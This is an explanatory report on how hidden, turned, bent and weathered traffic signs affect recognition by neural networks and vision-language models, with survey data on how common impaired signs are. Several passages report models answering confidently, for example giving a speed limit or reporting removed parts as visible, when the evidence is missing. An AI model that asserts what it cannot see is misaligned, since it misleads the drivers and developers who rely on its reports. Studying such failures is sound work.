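The team wrote short descriptions of the signs, then used two further prompts to GPT-4o to mark the answers against them. One prompt asked for a quality score from 0 to 10. The other, a strict check, asked only whether the answer meant the same as the description. The table combines the published counts.

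| Visible share | Answers | Scored above 7 | High scores that failed the strict check | Answers that scored above 7 and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 | 60% | 22% | 47% |
| 80% | 720 | 44% | 32% | 30% |
| 70% | 720 | 39% | 28% | 28% |
| 50% | 720 | 28% | 27% | 21% |
| 30% | 720 | 8% | 63% | 3% |
| 20% | 720 | 9% | 55% | 4% |
| 10% | 720 | 5% | 54% | 2% |

A high score was therefore much less reliable when little of the sign showed. The main reason is that answers that scored well and passed the strict check fell from 47 per cent of the total at full visibility to between 2 and 4 per cent at the three lowest levels. Answers that scored well but failed the strict check fell less, from 13 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent, so they made up most of the remaining high scores.

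Systems can still give vague answers when a sign is heavily covered, probably because its colour or outline can reveal that it is a warning. The researchers give the example of a sign that requires drivers to slow down until they can stop immediately. An answer about reducing speed and proceeding with caution sounds right but leaves out the need to be able to stop.

The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because only 37 to 66 answers scored above 7 at the three lowest levels. The strict check also rejected some answers that a person would accept. One researcher marked 49 answers by hand, accepting 17 that the check had rejected and rejecting none that it had accepted. The real failure rates are therefore probably lower, for both clear and covered signs.

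GPT-4o often missed the meaning of uncovered signs, as did other models. In *SignReasoner* (2026), which added no cover to the signs, the best vision-language model without extra training described 68 per cent of them correctly. Part of the error on covered signs therefore comes from trouble understanding signs in general.

### Newer models and missing evidence

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now an old model. Tests of newer models on hidden objects show how the models respond when the evidence for an answer is missing. These tests use furniture, physics experiments and everyday photographs, so they can't give an error rate for road signs.

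Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, placed furniture between the camera and an object in computer-generated rooms and asked eight models about the object's position, distance and size. GPT-4o answered 44 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, and the newer GPT-5.4 answered 59 per cent. But when less than 5 per cent of the object was visible and the correct reply was "cannot determine", GPT-4o gave that reply 64 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 21 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 23 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also newer than GPT-4o, did better than GPT-5.4 on both types of question, scoring 63 per cent on the answerable ones and 51 per cent on the unanswerable ones.

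The instructions strongly affect how often a model says it can't tell what happened. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on videos in which a wall hides the outcome of a physical event. Under ordinary instructions, the models said they couldn't tell in 0.3 to 24 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 22 per cent of them, but in 89 per cent when the prompt told it to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

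Pramono and colleagues could often tell from the internal activity of an open Qwen model whether a question was answerable, even when the model answered regardless. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that models often reported an essential part of an object as visible after the researchers had removed it from the picture. If a car's software prompts such a model only for the speed limit, the model will probably give a number even when leaves hide the digits.

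Blur can lower a model's accuracy more than covering part of the picture does. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a random block of medium strength lowered the accuracy of the open model InternVL3.5-8B by 4.9 percentage points, while blur like that from a zooming camera lowered it by 11.7. A sign that is both far away and partly covered loses detail from both blur and covering.

Snow both hides objects and lowers contrast. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tests models with questions about videos in poor conditions. GPT-6 Luna answered 84 per cent correctly in the lightest snow and 70 per cent in the heaviest, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92 to 80 per cent. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) found that Gemini 3, a general model, had a higher mAP@50 than two purpose-built detectors on traffic scenes with rain, snow and difficult light. That result covers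 traffic objects in general, so it doesn't establish how well Gemini 3 reads a snow-covered sign.

### People and models on the same pictures

Some errors on hidden objects are unavoidable, so a comparison with people helps show how much models could improve. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, asked 20 people to name partly hidden objects, mostly animals, in frames from real videos. Each person saw 200 of the 552 frames. The researchers dropped the two least accurate people and compared the rest with networks trained on unobstructed views of the same 23 kinds of object.

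People correctly named 95 per cent of fully visible objects, 86 per cent of those up to half hidden and 80 per cent of those more than half hidden. The best version of Swin, a newer type of network, scored 94, 84 and 77 per cent. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, scored 76, 70 and 59 per cent. The best network was only about 3 percentage points behind people on partly hidden objects. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that better models could do only slightly better on such pictures.

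People and Swin did about equally well when solid grey boxes hid most of the object, but Swin fell about 9 points behind when grids and slanting lines covered the same total area. Kassaw and colleagues suspect this is because Swin divides an image into patches of four by four pixels. A large box hides some patches completely and leaves others clear, while a fine grid covers part of almost every patch. Leaves and fences resemble the grid more than the box, so tests with solid rectangles may overstate how well networks recognise objects behind foliage.

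In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap. They added realistic computer-generated objects to photographs and asked 22 vision-language models whether something was hidden, how much of it was hidden, and what the hidden part looked like. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62 per cent overall. Three volunteers, who each answered a sample of 500 questions, averaged 90 per cent. On questions about an object's complete appearance, the models' average fell from 57 per cent when the object was lightly covered to 37 per cent when at least 40 per cent of it was hidden.

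One of these questions showed a blue wheelchair sign that was 44 per cent covered and offered four descriptions of the full symbol. Only one of the 22 models chose correctly, although random guessing would have produced five or six right answers. But the options differed in details such as whether the seated figure was rounded or angular. A driver can recognise a disabled parking space without knowing such details, so some of the 21 models that answered wrongly may still have recognised the sign.

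The two studies probably got different results in large part because they used different tasks. Naming an object from its visible parts is close to what a sign classifier does, and the networks in the first study were trained for that task. Describing the hidden parts is harder, and the models in the second study had no special training for it. Neither study measured how well people read covered road signs, so the human advantage on those signs could be smaller or larger than 3 points.

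### Whether artificial covers predict real ones

Kassaw and colleagues also compared real covers with artificial ones. They pasted boxes, patterns and cut-out objects onto pictures of uncovered signs from their collection, then ran the same networks on these pictures and on those with real covers. These are the results for real covers and white boxes.

| Network | No cover | Up to half hidden, real | Up to half hidden, box | Over half hidden, real | Over half hidden, box |
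|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 65% | 74% | 47% | 50% |
| Swin | 89% | 75% | 88% | 59% | 72% |
| ViT | 80% | 66% | 41% | 48% | 32% |

Real covers hurt most networks more than pasted white boxes did. With up to half of the object hidden, Swin lost 14 percentage points to real covers and only 1 to white boxes. Some of this difference may come from the pictures, because the boxes hid objects that had been in plain view, while the real covers came from other scenes, where one animal might stand behind another of the same kind. ViT, which works on patches as Swin does, did far worse with pasted boxes than with real covers.

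Artificial covers were much better at ranking the networks. Across 14 combinations of network and training method, the rankings were similar for every type of cover, and the similarity was statistically significant. ViT was again the exception, ranking eighth under light real cover but last under every type of light artificial cover. A developer who relied on pasted boxes would have rejected it unfairly.

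In the sticker experiment, the artificial results matched the real ones better because both tests hid the same features. The 30 sign was the most sensitive type in the edited pictures and among the worst in the drive tests, and the stop sign was the most robust in both. An artificial cover can therefore predict a real failure when it hides the same strokes as the real cover and blends in with the photograph, but a plain rectangle in a random place does neither.

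The evidence on training is weaker. *Now You See Me* (2023) found that training on artificially covered objects improved results on others like them, and that the benefit grew with the size of the cover. It left tests on real covers to future work. The team in Bishkek and Tashkent ran such a test with signs. After training on pictures with squares and stripes pasted onto them, its networks scored between 55 and 82 per cent on real covered signs. YOLO11x had scored 64 per cent without the pasted shapes. That figure is within the range, and the team doesn't give separate scores for the two networks, so it is unclear whether the shapes helped or harmed.

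Tests with real foliage and simulated snow don't yet show how partial cover alone affects sign recognition. *Traffic Sign Recognition with Deep Learning* introduces a Brazilian dataset with real vegetation, but it labels signs behind leaves as a separate class, so a network can classify them correctly by detecting the leaves without reading the signs. *Traffic Sign Detection Related to Weather Variations* adds simulated rain and snow to real road video and reports a marked fall in accuracy, but the simulation changes blur and contrast as well as covering parts of the signs.

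Pasted rectangles show how much a known amount of cover changes a network's answer for one picture, and they can help in choosing between networks. Catalogue images show whether a model can still identify a sign's meaning from the part left visible, but they don't test whether a detector can find the sign in a street. Street photographs give the best indication of the error rate when real branches and vans cover signs, but volunteers can only photograph signs they notice, so completely hidden signs will rarely appear.

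The results are most consistent for heavy cover. In the street photographs, errors were most common when more than 50 to 60 per cent of a sign was hidden, and GPT-4o gave almost no good answers when visibility fell from 50 to 30 per cent. For light cover, the results range from almost no harm with random stickers to a loss of 14 points with real obstructions. None of these experiments compared photographs of the same signs taken from the same lane before and after a crew cut back the branches, which would separate the effect of the leaves from that of the camera and the street.

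## Experiments with turned, leaning and bent signs

A turned or leaning sign is unobstructed, so when a recogniser misreads it, the cause is the sign's changed shape in the image. Much of the evidence on such failures comes from experiments with everyday objects. Tests that turn real traffic signs in measured steps seem to be rare.

### Everyday objects at unusual angles

For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought detailed computer models of 30 vehicles and street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, and drew them against a plain background. They showed the pictures to Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, which are sorted into 1,000 types. The network named 83 per cent correctly when the objects appeared at ordinary angles. When each object's orientation, position and distance were chosen at random, accuracy on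 the median object was 3 per cent.

That drop overstates the effect of rotation, because the random distances made many objects small, and most correct answers came from objects close to the camera. To isolate rotation, the team ran a second test that started from views the network had identified correctly and changed one angle at a time to random values. Turning the object about its vertical axis, as a sign turns on its post, caused errors in 69 per cent of cases, and tipping it in the other two directions caused errors in 83 and 81 per cent. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically about 10 degrees.

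These error rates don't carry over to signs, because a sign has only one printed face, whereas a bus turned at random may show its roof or its back. The team's attempt to reduce the errors is more useful. They retrained an older network on unusual views of the 30 objects, and its error rate on random views of those objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent. On seven new objects of the same types, it was still 89 per cent. Signs of the same type within a country vary much less in design than fire engines do, so the result for familiar objects is probably the better guide to what training on turned signs could achieve.

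Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a simpler change in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotating flat pictures by up to 30 degrees either way, which has the same effect as a sign leaning sideways. In one test, they chose angles at random. In the other, they tried 31 evenly spaced angles and counted a picture as wrong if the network misclassified it at any of them. They then repeated the tests on networks trained with rotated and shifted copies of the pictures.

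| Pictures | Training | Upright | Random angle | Worst of 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Standard | 99.3% | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Handwritten digits | With altered copies | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Small photographs | Standard | 92.6% | 75.4% | 24.7% |
| Small photographs | With altered copies | 90.0% | 91.1% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet | With altered copies | 66.0% | 69.3% | 47.3% |

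The random angles are the better guide to leaning signs, since the angle at which wind or a lorry leaves a sign isn't chosen to do the most harm. With standard training, random angles lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on digits and 8 on ImageNet. Training on altered copies almost removed the problem for digits. On ImageNet it barely helped, and accuracy on upright pictures fell by 10 points. A more demanding method worked better there. The team made ten random alterations of each training picture and trained the network on the one it handled worst. This raised accuracy at the worst angle to 61 per cent without reducing accuracy on upright pictures. Traffic signs come in a limited number of fixed designs, so they probably behave more like the digits than like ImageNet's photographs.

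Unlike those two experiments, ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, used photographs of real objects that people had deliberately turned. Thousands of paid workers photographed household objects at home, following an app's instructions on how to turn the object, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these 50,000 photographs than on ImageNet's own. Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the easiest and hardest rotations, and by about 15 points between camera positions and between rooms.

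Part of the overall drop came from clutter. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) questioned the original comparison because the networks had to name one object in a scene that often contained several. Running them on the object alone improved performance by 20 to 30 per cent, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). A sign classifier already gets a cropped picture, so ObjectNet's overall drop overstates how much an odd angle would hurt its performance.

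### People and newer models

Networks trained on far more pictures are better at recognising objects from odd angles. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks, trained on between 300 million and 3.6 billion images, were quite robust. *Objaverse* (2022) still reported a sharp drop between how often a model recognised an object in at least one of 12 views, drawn from random directions, and how often it recognised the object in a single view. But a model will usually do better with 12 chances than with one, so the gap between those scores exaggerates the effect of angle.

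Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and models the same test. The researchers drew 51 objects both upright and rotated, making 147 pictures, and offered two possible names for each picture. In some trials, people saw the picture for only a fraction of a second before a flickering pattern replaced it.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
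|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so if the five networks guessed whenever they failed to recognise an object, their score of 67 per cent means they recognised only about a third of the rotated objects. The test was harder for them because the team had picked nearly half of the rotated views from those that another network, EfficientNet, had misread. On the views that EfficientNet got right, the five networks scored 80 per cent.

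The networks tended to fail on the same pictures, but not on those that people got wrong when hurried. For example, the networks classified a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, which Ollikka and colleagues attributed to its match-like legs. People seemed to go by the overall shape.

All the models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them. Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well as people with unlimited time, so a general model could already handle objects at odd angles. The test doesn't show whether it could read the digits on a small, distant sign, because the objects were large, sharp and had no background.

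### How leaning, turning and bending differ

Ollikka and colleagues also describe earlier work in which networks trained on rotated pictures did well when a picture was rotated within the image plane, but still did poorly when the object turned in depth.

A sideways lean rotates the sign within the image. If the sign leans by an angle θ, a point x to the right of the centre and y above it moves to:

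(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

Rotating a sign within the picture doesn't change the distances between its points, so each stroke of a digit keeps its length and thickness. Software that knows the angle can therefore rotate the picture back with almost no loss.

A leaning sign can still lose some detail because detectors usually draw upright boxes. A square sign leaning by 30 degrees needs a box 37 per cent wider and taller than an upright one does. If the software then scales every box to the same size, the sign is only 73 per cent of its usual width and height in the image given to the classifier. A round sign avoids this loss because it fits the same box at any angle.

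Turning a sign about its post makes it look narrower, so at 60 degrees a digit that was 10 pixels wide occupies five. Software can stretch the digit back to 10 pixels, but it still contains only five columns of recorded detail. Perspective also makes the nearer edge look slightly taller, by about 3.5 per cent on a 0.6-metre sign turned by 60 degrees and seen from 15 metres. A forward or backward lean reduces the sign's apparent height in the same way, but a lean of 20 degrees reduces it by only 6 per cent.

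Training pictures of turned signs are easy to produce because signs are flat. From one sharp, head-on photograph, software can calculate how a sign looks from any angle in front of it, then shrink and blur the result to imitate distance. The same method doesn't work for a bus, because a photograph of its front doesn't show its side. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* warns that augmentation is no easy fix for everyday objects, since developers would need to collect a very large number of photographs of them in unusual positions.

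Bending is harder to undo because different parts of the plate face in different directions. Suppose a lorry folds the right half of a 30 sign back by 60 degrees, and the camera sees the left half head-on. If the flat sign was 40 pixels wide, the left half is still 20 pixels wide, but the right half shrinks to 10. A flat sign turned by 41 degrees would also appear 30 pixels wide, and software could restore its proportions by stretching it back to 40. The same stretch makes the left half of the folded sign 27 pixels wide and the right half 13. The 3 is then too wide and the 0 too narrow, and no single stretch corrects both. A sharper fold can hide part of the face.

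Bent signs appear in research on maintenance. Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025), in *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, trained vision-language models to describe the condition of signs, including crooked frames, warped plates and bends. They made some of the damaged examples by altering pictures of undamaged signs. The models assess whether a sign needs repair, so the results don't show whether a car could still read it.

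### Tests on signs

In *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring how far a sign can turn before a recogniser stops recognising it. They trained YOLOv7, a network that finds and classifies objects in one step, on European street pictures and then showed it a stop sign from different angles. The network still recognised the sign with high confidence beyond 45 degrees and began to miss it only after 70.

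At 70 degrees, a sign appears 34 per cent as wide as it does head-on. A sign 200 pixels wide head-on is still 68 pixels wide at that angle, but one 40 pixels wide shrinks to 14. The limit of 70 degrees is therefore unlikely to hold at every distance.

A stop sign is also an easy case. Riya and colleagues found that the network identified red octagons as stop signs with more than 80 per cent confidence even when they carried the letters KFC. It recognised a green octagon with the word STOP about as confidently. Adding patches of snow over the top of the octagon could make the network miss the sign, but covering the same amount at the bottom did not. These results suggest that the network relied heavily on the outline, which is much easier to recognise than small digits when a sign is turned. The training data had only four categories, one of which covered speed-limit signs of every value,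 so the network could not have told a turned 30 from a turned 80. The ordinary test set contained only nine stop signs.

Reading text is closer to reading a speed limit. Feng, Ballem and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology*, tested software that could help blind people read signs. They fixed a street-name sign, several warning notices and a row of numbers to a board, and a volunteer carried a camera along a straight seven-metre path. The board stood either at the far end of the path or 15 or 30 degrees to one side, as seen from the start. The software read fewer characters correctly at wider viewing angles and faster walking speeds.

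Squeezed letters may be only part of the reason, since a sign seen at 30 degrees keeps 87 per cent of its width. A board to one side also sits nearer the edge of the picture and moves further out as the walker approaches. In a separate test with the volunteer standing still, the board was out of view of the phone's main camera beyond 30 degrees. The walking test is realistic in that roadside signs drift across a car's camera image in a similar way, but it doesn't separate the effect of viewing angle from that of position in the frame. The standing tests covered angles of up to 75 degrees, but only distances of one to seven metres, which is very close for a driver.

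Signs often suffer physical damage as they age. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), working in Seoul and Munich, collected 4,529 pictures of signs, half of them damaged, and trained a network to add realistic cracks, rust, fading and dirt to pictures of clean signs. A program then adjusted the wear on each sign to make a classifier misread it, and succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the pictures on average, across two datasets and eight types of classifier.

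Ordinary weathering did much less harm than deliberately chosen wear. On photographs of signs with real damage, a classifier with standard training was right 90.1 per cent of the time. Training with common distortions such as blur raised this to 93.4 per cent, and training with the simulated wear raised it to 95.4 per cent, about halving the errors made with standard training. Awan (2026), in *SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness*, reported in the trade press that the deliberately chosen wear fooled classifiers but did not give the accuracy on real damage, so a reader could easily conclude that most weathered signs defeat these systems.

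The simulation changes the sign's surface but not its shape. Irshad and colleagues list geometric deformation among the things it doesn't model, so the improvement from training on simulated wear may not extend to bent plates. They also printed worn "50" signs and photographed them from several distances and angles, and the classifier still misread them. But the program had chosen that wear to mislead the classifier, so we can't tell from the photographs how much harm the angle did by itself.

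### When rotation changes the meaning

Most signs should be read the same way however far the plate leans. Arrow signs are an exception because rotating one can turn it into a different sign. In Britain, a white arrow on a blue disc means "ahead only" when it points up and "turn right" when it points right. A diagonal arrow pointing down to the left means "keep left", and a quarter turn makes it "keep right". If one of its fixings fails, an "ahead only" disc can rotate while still facing the traffic squarely, and a recogniser that correctly reads the rotated plate as "turn right" will give the car the wrong instruction.

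Developers have to limit how far they rotate their training pictures, because rotation can make one sign look like another. An "ahead only" arrow leaning 45 degrees to the right is halfway to "turn right". If a developer rotates the upright arrow by 80 degrees and keeps the old label, the network learns to classify what is almost a "turn right" sign as "ahead only". A network designed to ignore rotation completely couldn't tell the two signs apart. Similarly, a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a give-way triangle rotated by 60 degrees has the outline of a warning sign.

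Software can use the edges of a square sign to measure how far it leans, then straighten the picture before reading the arrow. A round sign has the same outline however far it rotates, and if it has slipped on an upright post, the post doesn't show the rotation either. The car would then have to check the arrow against a map or the visible layout of the junction.

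## Surveys of how many street signs are hidden or damaged

How much the errors in these experiments matter on the road depends on how often cars encounter hidden, turned or damaged signs. Road authorities have inspected many signs, mostly to decide which ones to replace. Their figures vary from about 2 to 28 per cent, largely because they counted different things in different ways.

### Two surveys of Utah's signs

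For *Plan Recommendation for Traffic Sign Management* (2012), Heaslip, Boggs and colleagues examined 1,716 signs on Utah's state roads by hand. They measured retroreflectivity, a sign's ability to send headlight beams back towards the driver, and recorded any damage. Ninety-three per cent of the signs met the national minimum for retroreflectivity, but 28 per cent had major damage, which the team defined as damage that substantially reduced legibility.

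Both figures can be true because a sign can reflect light well and still be hard to read. Of the 487 signs with major damage, 381 passed the reflectivity test, so an authority that checked only reflectivity would have left them in place.

Much of this damage might not affect a camera in daylight. Cracking accounted for 148 of the 487 damaged signs. The team recommended recording every cracked sign as having major damage, because cracks in the oldest type of sheeting usually meant the sign had become too dull at night. Vandalism accounted for another 160. Heaslip and colleagues note that paintballs and eggs have little effect on legibility by day, although bullet holes, stickers and spray paint can make a sign harder to read at any hour. Bending was the main damage on only 48 signs, or 2.8 per cent of all those surveyed.

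A second survey covered the same authority's roads in 2012. A vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner recorded the signs at motorway speed. Khalilikhah (2013), in *Effects of Climate and Location on Traffic Signs Deterioration*, analysed the records of more than 97,000 signs, of which 5 per cent were graded fair and 1.7 per cent poor. According to Khalilikhah and Heaslip (2017), in *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers*, a trained operator identified the damage from daytime pictures.

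The hand survey's figure is four times the vehicle survey's, and its rates for individual kinds of damage are also higher. Bending affected 2.8 per cent of signs in the hand survey and 0.6 per cent in the vehicle survey. For vandalism, the figures were 9.3 and 1.5 per cent. The hand survey's omission of overhead signs, which vandals rarely reach, explains little of the difference. Excluding signs more than ten feet above the road would raise the vehicle survey's vandalism rate to only 1.8 per cent.

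Two other differences probably matter more. A person standing in front of a sign notices cracks and small marks that don't show in a picture taken from a moving vehicle. The hand survey wasn't a random sample, since the team favoured junctions and signs with a known installation date. The vehicle survey is the better guide for a car's camera by day, because damage that an operator can't see in a detailed picture is unlikely to make a recogniser fail.

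The vehicle survey is less useful for estimating how many signs are hidden. It lists 127 signs with an obstructed view and seven with a temporary obstruction, together 0.14 per cent of the total. Utah is dry, and the survey covered state highways, so hidden signs may be much more common on leafy streets elsewhere. The survey would probably also have missed any sign completely hidden behind a tree.

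### Turned, fallen and missing signs

The vehicle survey counted 585 bent signs and 78 fallen ones, but it had no category for signs that were leaning or had turned on their posts. The vehicle did record which way each sign faced. Comparing that with the direction of the road could reveal turned signs, although software would have to allow for signs that crews had angled deliberately.

To count missing signs, an inspector needs a list of the signs that should be there. In 2024, Poland's state auditor, Najwyższa Izba Kontroli, compared roads with their approved sign plans. On five stretches, its inspectors found signs that were missing, misplaced or absent from the plan. They found only one sign in poor condition and none that was unreadable, so a survey of condition alone would have found almost nothing wrong with these roads.

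Inspections from street images can cover far more road than inspections on foot. In Spain, the road association Asociación Española de la Carretera (2025) replaced the visual inspections it had used for 40 years with cameras and AI, and covered 4,000 kilometres, ten times as much as before. Its earlier audit, *La red viaria, comprometida por la reducción de la inversión en mantenimiento*, estimated that 330,000 Spanish signs needed replacing. That figure is useful for budgeting, but estimating a driver's chance of meeting such a sign would also require the total number of signs.

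### Damage per year in North Carolina

For *Field Investigation of Highway Sign Damage Rates and Inspector Accuracy*, Immaneni, Rasdorf and colleagues rode at night with state crews in five of North Carolina's 14 road divisions in early 2005 and noted which signs the crews rejected. They estimated that 2.37 per cent of signs a year were damaged badly enough to need replacing.

This is a yearly rate, whereas the Utah figures describe signs at one point in time. Crews inspected motorways every year, other main roads every two years and minor roads every three, so they could find several years' damage on a single ride. On these rides, they rejected 78 signs for damage by people and 60 for natural damage, with some signs in both groups. If these counts cover the same 1,681 signs as the yearly rate, between 5 and 8 per cent of the signs were damaged when the crews drove past. That is close to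 the 6.7 per cent from Utah's vehicle survey, even though the crews judged signs at night and by their own standards.

The share of signs that are damaged at any moment is roughly the yearly damage rate multiplied by the number of years a damaged sign stays up. If 2.37 per cent of signs were damaged each year and each stayed up for three years, about 7 per cent would be damaged at any moment. If each were replaced after one year, the share would be just over 2 per cent.

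The yearly rate is probably too low. Crews replaced knocked-down signs as soon as they found them. In autumn they replaced signs hit by mowers, and in early winter those damaged by gunshots. They had already replaced most of these signs by the time the researchers joined them. Immaneni and colleagues used the state's spending on signs to estimate that crews replaced 4.7 per cent of signs a year because of damage.

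The rate varied from zero in one division to 5.7 per cent in another. A storm had apparently bent many signs in the worst division, but the researchers thought inspectors' standards and budgets also affected the rate. A crew with little money may keep a sign that another crew would replace, so whether a sign is judged "beyond use" depends partly on what the authority can afford.

### Signs hidden by lorries

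A lorry can hide even a sign in perfect condition from an approaching car. Weekley (2012) simulated this in *Future Managed Motorways Concept Development*, a Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) study for England's Highways Agency, which was considering putting direction signs beside the motorway instead of above it.

In the model, a car driver's eyes are 1.05 metres above the road, the place name on the sign is 3.5 metres up, and lorries are between 4 and 5 metres tall. Because the lorries are taller than both the driver's eyes and the name, the driver can't see over them and has to see the name through a gap between them. If the name were only 1.5 metres up, ordinary cars would hide it too.

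Weekley's dimensions also show how long one lorry blocks the view. Suppose a car is in the second lane, and a lorry 16.5 metres long keeps pace with it in the first lane, with its rear 30 metres ahead of the driver's eyes. The lorry hides the name from about 132 to 46 metres before the sign. If drivers can read the large letters from 180 metres, as in the model, then at 54 mph this driver has two seconds to read the name before the lorry blocks it and almost two seconds afterwards, though another lorry could block the sign during either period. A camera in the same position with a 60-degree field of view would lose the sign about 15 metres before passing it, which cuts the second period to 1.3 seconds.

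Weekley concluded that when lorries make up 15 per cent of the traffic, 18 per cent of drivers on a four-lane motorway without a hard shoulder would not get a full second's view of the name unless they changed how they were driving, compared with 15 per cent on a three-lane motorway with a hard shoulder. These numbers are approximate. The detailed results in the same document put the four-lane figure at more than a quarter. The model's margin of error is 3 percentage points, so the two types of road may not differ.

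More lorries and lower signs made the problem worse, while moving the sign further from the road made no clear difference. In the simulation, repeating the sign half a mile later lowered the share of drivers who missed the message by only about 5 percentage points. If 18 per cent of drivers missed each sign and the two views were independent, only about 3 per cent would miss both. But a car at 54 mph gains only about 30 metres on a lorry at 52 mph over half a mile, so the same lorry often hides both signs.

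The simulated road was straight and flat, and nobody changed lanes or speed. Weekley expected fewer blocked views in practice, since drivers can slow down or speed up to see a sign. This may help a car's camera less, because a driver who relies on the dashboard for the speed limit has no reason to change speed so the camera can see the sign.

### What drivers say about foliage

RAC's *Blooming spring! Three-quarters of drivers say speed limit signs are most likely* reports a survey of 2,027 motorists that the British breakdown company commissioned in August 2023. Of these, 53 per cent said they frequently saw obscured signs and 39 per cent said they occasionally did. Seventy-four per cent said foliage was most likely to cover speed limit signs, and 52 per cent said 30 mph signs were the worst affected. Among drivers who had noticed hidden signs, 42 per cent said they had accidentally broken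 the speed limit as a result.

These are percentages of drivers, so they don't show what share of signs is hidden. One overgrown sign on a busy commuter road can annoy thousands of people every day. Drivers may also name 30 mph signs most often because Britain has so many of them. Memory biases the answers upward because a hidden sign that causes a fright is easy to remember, and downward because drivers can't report signs they never notice. Ninety-two per cent of respondents realised that a sign was hidden only as they passed it, when it would be too late for a forward-facing camera to read it.

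The answers also depend on the wording of the question and the type of road. In a poll of more than 16,000 drivers, The AA's *Overgrown road signs* (2017) found that 40 per cent thought overgrown speed-limit and warning signs were causing problems on local roads. By contrast, Transport Scotland's *Lighting, markings, signage, laybys and parking facilities* reports that 62 per cent of people surveyed in 2024 were satisfied with the visibility of signs on Scotland's trunk roads, the main routes between cities. In the RAC survey, 48 per cent of drivers said signs were most overgrown on country roads, while 9 per cent said urban roads.

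### The chance of meeting an impaired sign

Even a small share of bad signs can affect many journeys. If a share p of signs is impaired and each sign's condition is independent of the others, the chance of passing at least one impaired sign among n signs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 6.7 per cent of signs are impaired, a trip past 20 signs has about a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.933²⁰) of including at least one impaired sign. This figure changes greatly with the definition of "impaired".

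| Utah survey | What counts as impaired | Share of signs | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Major damage | 28% | Over 99% |
| By vehicle | Fair or poor condition | 6.7% | 75% |
| By vehicle | Poor condition | 1.7% | 29% |
| By vehicle | Bent | 0.6% | 11% |
| By vehicle | Obstructed view | 0.14% | 3% |

The conditions of real signs aren't independent, because the same weather, vandals and maintenance crews affect whole stretches of road. In the vehicle survey, 3.8 per cent of signs inside Utah's towns and cities were in fair or poor condition, compared with 9.4 per cent outside them and 16 per cent above 2,500 metres. Problem signs can also cluster much more tightly. In *Signs obscured* (2025), a report on the street-fault website FixMyStreet, an Oxfordshire resident complained that vegetation hid more than half of the 30 mph signs on the way into Wantage.

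Clustering makes a trip less likely to include any impaired signs, but more likely to include several. At the separate rates for town and country, a trip past 20 signs has a 53 per cent chance of including an impaired sign in town and an 86 per cent chance outside. If each trip stays in one kind of area, and trips divide between the two as the signs do, the overall chance is 70 per cent instead of 75. In the extreme case, where the signs on a trip are either all impaired or all sound, it would be only 6.7 per cent. The average across all trips is 1.3 impaired signs per trip under each of these assumptions. Several impaired signs in a row are worse than the same number spread out, because a car that misreads one sign can't use the next to correct the error if that sign is hidden too.

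An impaired sign won't necessarily cause a car to make a mistake. Utah's surveys included mileposts and route markers, which don't affect the speed limit on a dashboard, and many dented or dirty signs are still easy to read. In experiments by Irshad and colleagues, a classifier with standard training misread about 10 per cent of photographs of signs with real damage. If that rate applied to the 6.7 per cent of Utah signs in fair or poor condition, and errors were independent, about one trip in eight would include a misread damaged sign. But the photographs were already cropped to the sign, and Utah's mix of damage may be milder or more severe, so the true figure could differ widely. The estimate also leaves out errors on undamaged signs, including signs hidden by a passing lorry, which no survey of sign condition would count.

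## Signs in the wrong place and signs that do not apply

A clean, upright sign would pass a survey of sign condition even if it were in the wrong place or meant for other traffic. To avoid showing the wrong speed limit, a car has to work out whether each sign it reads applies to it.

The European Union's (2023) rules for intelligent speed assistance define the applicable speed limit as the highest legal speed for the road and the vehicle's category. They call the figure that the car's system arrives at the "perceived speed limit". In British law, according to *Traffic Signs Manual Chapter 1*, a traffic sign may apply to all traffic or to "any specified class of traffic", and the government must have prescribed or authorised it.

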